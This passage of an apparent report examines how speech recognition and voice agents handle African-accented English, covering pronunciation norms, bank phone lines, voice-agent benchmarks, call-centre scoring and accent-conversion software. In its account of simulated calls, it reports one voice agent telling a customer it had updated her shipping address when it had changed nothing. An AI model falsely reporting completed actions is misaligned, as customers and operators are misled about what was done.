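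Under one proposal, teachers would aim for intelligibility and stop treating the British accent as the only acceptable one. They would learn the common features of Nigerian English, work out which of them prevent understanding, and concentrate lessons on those. Tests would accept well-documented Nigerian pronunciations and include recordings of Nigerian speakers.

The case for an external standard is mostly practical. Dictionaries and recordings already describe British pronunciation in detail, while linguists are still documenting Nigerian norms, which vary by region and first language. A student who plans to study in Manchester also needs British listeners to understand her, though she doesn't need a British accent for that.

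In practice, the two aims overlap. Okpala and colleagues list vowel length, central vowels and simplified consonant clusters among the features that can affect understanding, so a teacher following their proposal might still spend time on the difference between "leave" and "live". She would probably spend less on "think" pronounced with a "t" if her pupils' listeners understood it. Okpala and colleagues base their proposal on earlier research and call for classroom trials but report none, so the paper doesn't show that this approach makes pupils easier to understand or less insecure.

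Software can undermine a school's choice between these aims. Cunningham and colleagues include pronunciation norms among the design decisions that work like a language policy. If a Nigerian school aims for intelligibility but buys an app trained on American and British speech, the app will still reward pupils for sounding American or British.

Duolingo's test has a related problem. Its scoring criteria for pronunciation include intelligibility, and the example measure in its manual is the recogniser's confidence. This reflects how easily a machine can transcribe the speaker, which may differ from how easily a lecturer or another student can understand them. A test maker could check by asking listeners from several countries, including Nigeria, to write down what they hear in a sample of answers. If the listeners understand Nigerian speakers as well as others but the recogniser is less confident,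 the test is penalising an accent that people can follow.

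## Consequences in customer service

Callers to an automated phone line cannot see the software's transcript to check it for errors, and a misheard name can end the call before anyone deals with the request. Call centres also use speech software to score how their own staff talk and, more recently, to change how they sound.

### One call to a bank

Suppose Ngozi phones her bank in Enugu and says "Send fifteen thousand naira to Chidi Okonkwo". An automated line typically handles the call like this:

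1. A recogniser turns her speech into text.
2. Other software guesses her intent, meaning what she wants the bank to do. Here it is a transfer.
3. The line checks her identity, for example by asking for her name and account number.
4. It carries out the request in the bank's systems.
5. If any step fails, it asks again, transfers her to a person or ends the call.

Some newer voice agents work directly from the sound, without a separate transcript, but they need the same details.

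When a customer phones her bank to send money, an automated line that transcribes "send" as "sent" will still treat the call as a transfer request. If it gets her name wrong, she fails the identity check and can't go any further. If it transcribes the payee's name, "Chidi", as "Judy", it finds no such payee and stops. Transcribing "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand" may be worse than any of these errors, because the transfer can go through for the wrong amount, and the bank will then count the call as a success.

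The request depends on four details: her name, her account number, the amount and the payee's name. If the line gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. The names are probably the hardest to recognize, since every system from outside Intron had an error rate of at least 60% on African names in tests by Ashungafac and colleagues. If the line gets each number right 95% of the time and each name right 60% of the time, it gets all four right 32% of the time.

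Errors caused by an accent or a name tend to recur when the caller repeats a detail. If the system asked once more for each wrong detail and the repeat corrected only one failure in five, the whole request would succeed 72% of the time. It would succeed 96% of the time if every repeat had a fresh 90% chance of being recognized correctly.

Errors caused by an accent aren't independent. In an extreme case, a bank's phone line might get all four details right for nine callers in ten and all four wrong for the tenth. Each detail would still be right 90% of the time, but 90% of calls would succeed, instead of the 66% expected if errors were independent. The bank's average success rate would be higher, but the same callers would fail every time.

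A bank can avoid some of these errors by letting callers type numbers on the keypad. If Ngozi types her account number and the amount, the system only has to recognize the two names from speech. If it gets each name right 90% of the time, it gets both right 81% of the time. If the system also read the request back before sending the money, Ngozi would catch a wrong amount, provided she was listening carefully.

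### Simulated calls with different accents

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested how often voice agents complete whole requests. A language model played the customer, a synthetic voice spoke its lines over a simulated phone connection, and the agent had to make the right changes in a company's database. The table shows the percentage of 114 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, that each company's agent completed:

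| Agent | American accents, no noise | Varied accents, no noise | Varied accents, noise and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71 | 60 | 45 |
| Google | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| xAI | 48 | 30 | 39 |
| Average | 55 | 44 | 38 |

When only the accents were changed, the score of xAI's agent fell by 18 points, while that of Google's fell by only one. A shop's choice of supplier could therefore matter a great deal to its callers, although Google's agent was also the least successful with Americans.

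These results provide little evidence about African callers. The five voices in the varied group were an elderly white woman, a Bangladeshi man, women from China and India, and a Senegalese man with a French accent. They also differed from the two American voices in mood and pace, and one was meant to sound far from the phone. The xAI agent did better with noise and interruptions added than with the accents alone, which suggests chance accounts for some of the differences. Ray and colleagues call the accent results only indicative because the voices were synthetic.

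The identity check was the main obstacle in the failed calls examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. In one call, the agent looked up an email address the customer hadn't given, failed to find it, and asked her to spell her name. Another agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without changing anything.

Better speech recognition would fix only part of the problem. The best voice agent completed 51% of the 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks with clear American speech, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. Many failures came from faulty reasoning after the agent had understood the words.

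The agents in that test date from late 2025 and early 2026. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested newer agents, including Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live, on a different and deliberately harder set of simulated calls, and they completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of them. The tasks differ too much to compare the newer agents with the earlier ones, but customer service by voice is clearly still difficult for them.

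### Recordings from African call centres

The main evidence on real African calls comes from one small part of AfriSpeech-MultiBench. Ashungafac and colleagues report word error rates of 23.20% for GPT-4o Transcribe, 24.69% for Whisper-large-v3 and 13.45% for Intron's Sahara V2. NVIDIA's small Parakeet model had a rate of 20.96%, almost the same as the first version of Sahara, at 20.08%.

All of these scores rest on 16 private recordings, totalling 0.8 hours, from 32 speakers in two countries. At 150 words a minute, that is about 7,200 words, so the difference between GPT-4o and Whisper is roughly 107 errors. One three-minute call on a bad line could account for it. Sahara V2's lead is large enough to take more seriously, but Intron hasn't released the recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test. According to the paper's limitations section, the benchmark leaves out private call-centre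 data, which contradicts the use of these recordings.

The 16 calls have 32 speakers, so each presumably has one agent and one customer. If so, the WER combines the speech of an employee, who may be wearing a good headset, with that of a caller, who could be standing in a market. An automated line has to recognize only the caller's speech, for which the error rate may well be higher. There are also no matching American or British calls to show the effect of accent.

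### Voice agents in South Africa

*Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026), a June article on the news site TechCentral, reported that imported voice agents were failing South African callers. It combines university research with claims by local companies that sell alternatives, and the two support different conclusions.

The claim about accents comes from Lloyd Matthew, chief executive of Untapped AI, a Cape Town company that sells voice agents and owns a call centre. He said that callers hang up significantly more often when they hear a robotic or foreign voice. His claim concerns the machine's accent rather than the caller's, and the article gives no figures for it. Untapped AI had made a similar case in a February press release, which ITWeb published as *SA’s AI voice automation breakthrough* (2026), and said that it had already solved the problem. Callers may well prefer a local voice,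 but an agent that has one can still misrecognise South African speech.

In *The real hurdle for South Africa's AI voicebots isn't the AI*, Von Maltitz (2026) blames delay. He heads another supplier, 1Stream, which provides phone systems to call centres. He wants an agent to reply in about 400 milliseconds and thinks callers notice something is wrong after 700. Many South African calls travel through servers overseas, which adds to the wait. All three agents in *τ-Voice* were too slow by his standard, taking 0.90 to 1.15 seconds on average to react in the noisy calls. However, delay affects all callers, whatever their accent.

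Computer scientists at the University of Cape Town trained MzansiLM, a small language model, on all 11 of South Africa's official written languages, nine of which have little text available for training. The model works with text, so it provides no evidence about how well phone lines recognise South African English. One of its makers says in African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) that it is "not a chatbot". Jan Buys, one of the project's leaders, told Mazodze that some larger models have limited support for isiZulu and that other systems translate the caller's words into English first. He couldn't say which method businesses use.

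The article makes a reasonable case that voice agents serve speakers of African languages badly, but it gives no error rate or count of failed calls for people speaking English. Untapped AI's local agent also has some of the limits the article describes. When a caller switches to an African language, it asks them to continue in English or Afrikaans. Cunningham and colleagues would call this a language policy, and for a caller who struggles in both languages, it is harsher than being transferred to a person.

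Buys advises businesses to ask suppliers what "language support" means and how to verify it. He also warns that a convincing South African voice could help fraudsters, because elderly people might trust a call they would otherwise find suspicious.

### Getting through to a person

Transferring a caller to a person limits the harm of a recognition error if it happens in time. 1Stream concedes that many voice systems "miss the moment to hand off to a person". In the simulated calls of *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although no task required a transfer. The angry and calm callers had different tasks, so anger may not explain the difference. A more useful measure would be how often agents transfer callers after getting their names wrong three times.

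Human agents may also be harder to reach. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI is taking the routine calls in South Africa and leaving human agents with harder problems that take longer. Suppose an automated line sends callers it can't understand to a queue with a 15-minute wait, and it fails to understand 10% of callers with one accent and 30% of callers with another. The average wait is then 1.5 minutes across the first group and 4.5 minutes across the second, even if the company treats everyone in the queue alike.

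No company appears to have published figures on completed calls, transfers, waiting times or complaints broken down by callers' accents. No African bank or phone company appears to have published a rule for when a misheard caller is transferred to a human agent. The harm to African callers therefore has to be inferred from error rates and simulations.

The share of calls completed would be a poor measure of a voice agent on its own. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) notes that the agent with the highest completion rate in *τ-Voice* also interrupted callers the most, and that asking a caller to repeat something doesn't mean the call recovers. It recommends also measuring wrong actions and extra work for the caller. A company should count hang-ups too, because a low transfer rate can look like efficiency when callers have given up. Half of Liang and Wassink's American respondents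 said that they stop using a voice tool when it fails to understand them.

### Software that scores agents

Call-centre managers have traditionally judged agents by listening to a few of their calls. Software can transcribe every call and check, for example, whether the agent gave a required warning. Suppose two agents take 100 calls each and give the warning every time, but the recogniser garbles it in 20 calls for the agent with the less familiar accent and in five for the other. Their scores are 80 and 95, and if pay depends on the score, the first agent earns less for the same work.

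The problem is worse for agents who help customers in more than one language. South African quality-assurance systems have historically prioritized English, according to TechCabal's *Botlhale AI bets big on South Africa’s multilingual call centres* (2025), a report on a local company that sells transcription and analysis for African languages. An agent who switches to isiZulu to calm an anxious customer may handle the call well and still get a low score.

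Automatic feedback can also help staff. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a financial services company introduced an AI tool to guide agents' training, the time agents spent on each call fell by 10%. Newer staff improved more, and customers became slightly more satisfied. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the feedback was equally accurate for agents with different accents.

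Agents need a way to challenge unfair scores. *Plural Voices* describes a March 2026 survey of 313 outsourcing and shared-services workers in the Philippines, in which people doing voice work reported pressure over their accents and few respondents knew how to contest a judgment. The survey wasn't representative, and there seems to be no comparable survey of African workers. An employer could check its own system cheaply by having people rescore a sample of recordings and comparing how the scores change for agents with different accents.

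### Software that changes an agent's accent

Accent-changing software alters an agent's pronunciation during the call, usually towards standard American or British English, but keeps their voice recognisable. Two suppliers, Sanas and Krisp, offered it for African accents in 2025. Sanas's website lists South African, Egyptian, Kenyan, Nigerian and Cameroonian English among the accents its software covers (Serai, 2025, *Meet the New Africa & UK Accent Translation Models*). Krisp announced a version for South African, Ugandan, Kenyan and Nigerian accents.

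Employers say that accent conversion software makes agents easier to understand. Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* quotes Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company that uses Sanas in India, as saying that the software shortens calls and raises customer satisfaction. Telus, a Canadian phone company, also says the software protects staff from harassment, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won’t* (2026). Krisp argues that accent conversion opens jobs to people whom employers would otherwise reject and removes the need for accent training, according to ITWeb Africa's *Krisp pilots AI-powered accent conversion for Africa*.

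The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate describes call-centre workers in India and the Philippines who face hostile customers, train to lose their accents and adopt American names. Software that changed their accents for them could spare them some of this effort and abuse.

The main objection to accent-modification software is that it treats the agent's accent as the problem, when the problem may be the customer's prejudice or lack of practice. In *Accentism for profit?* (2026), the linguists Babel and Cardoso call Telus's use of the software discriminatory to agents and a misrepresentation of identity to customers. They also value the effort people make to understand one another, which the software removes. If customers never hear a Kenyan accent, they get no practice at understanding one. Michel and colleagues note that some companies sell accent modification as a way to sound "professional",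 and they want employers to adopt policies that protect accent diversity.

Canadian unions complain that the software stops customers from realising that a company has moved its call centre abroad (Reevely, 2026). Announcing the software at the start of each call would largely address that complaint, but not Babel and Cardoso's charge of discrimination.

Accent conversion software can be a tool that agents turn on for abusive customers, but it becomes a new condition of employment if they must use it to keep their jobs. Krisp claims a 25% rise in agent satisfaction at companies that use its product, but CXM's *Krisp Expands Accent Conversion to British English, Targeting UK-Facing Offshore Operations* asks whether those agents had a meaningful choice.

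The evidence that the software makes African speakers clearer is also weak. Serai reports "significant clarity gains", which Sanas measured by the WER of one of NVIDIA's Parakeet recognisers. A recogniser that does badly on African accents will do better once the speech sounds more American, but a human customer may already have understood the original. Human listeners who tested Sanas's British output preferred it to the American output by 51.8 percentage points, but both were converted speech, so the result doesn't show that anyone preferred either to the agent's own voice.

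Changing an accent can introduce new errors. In *AccentCanvas* (2026), the method that came closest to the requested accent also had a higher WER than its competitors. When a Nigerian agent pronounces "leave" and "live" alike, the software has to select an American vowel for the word. If it selects the wrong one, the customer will hear the wrong word in a clear American accent, and the agent probably won't know.

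No one appears to have asked African call-centre workers, in a published study, whether the software reduces abuse or whether they want it. An employer could test the software by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts and counting how often customers insult agents or ask them to repeat themselves. Someone other than the employer should then ask the agents which shifts they preferred.
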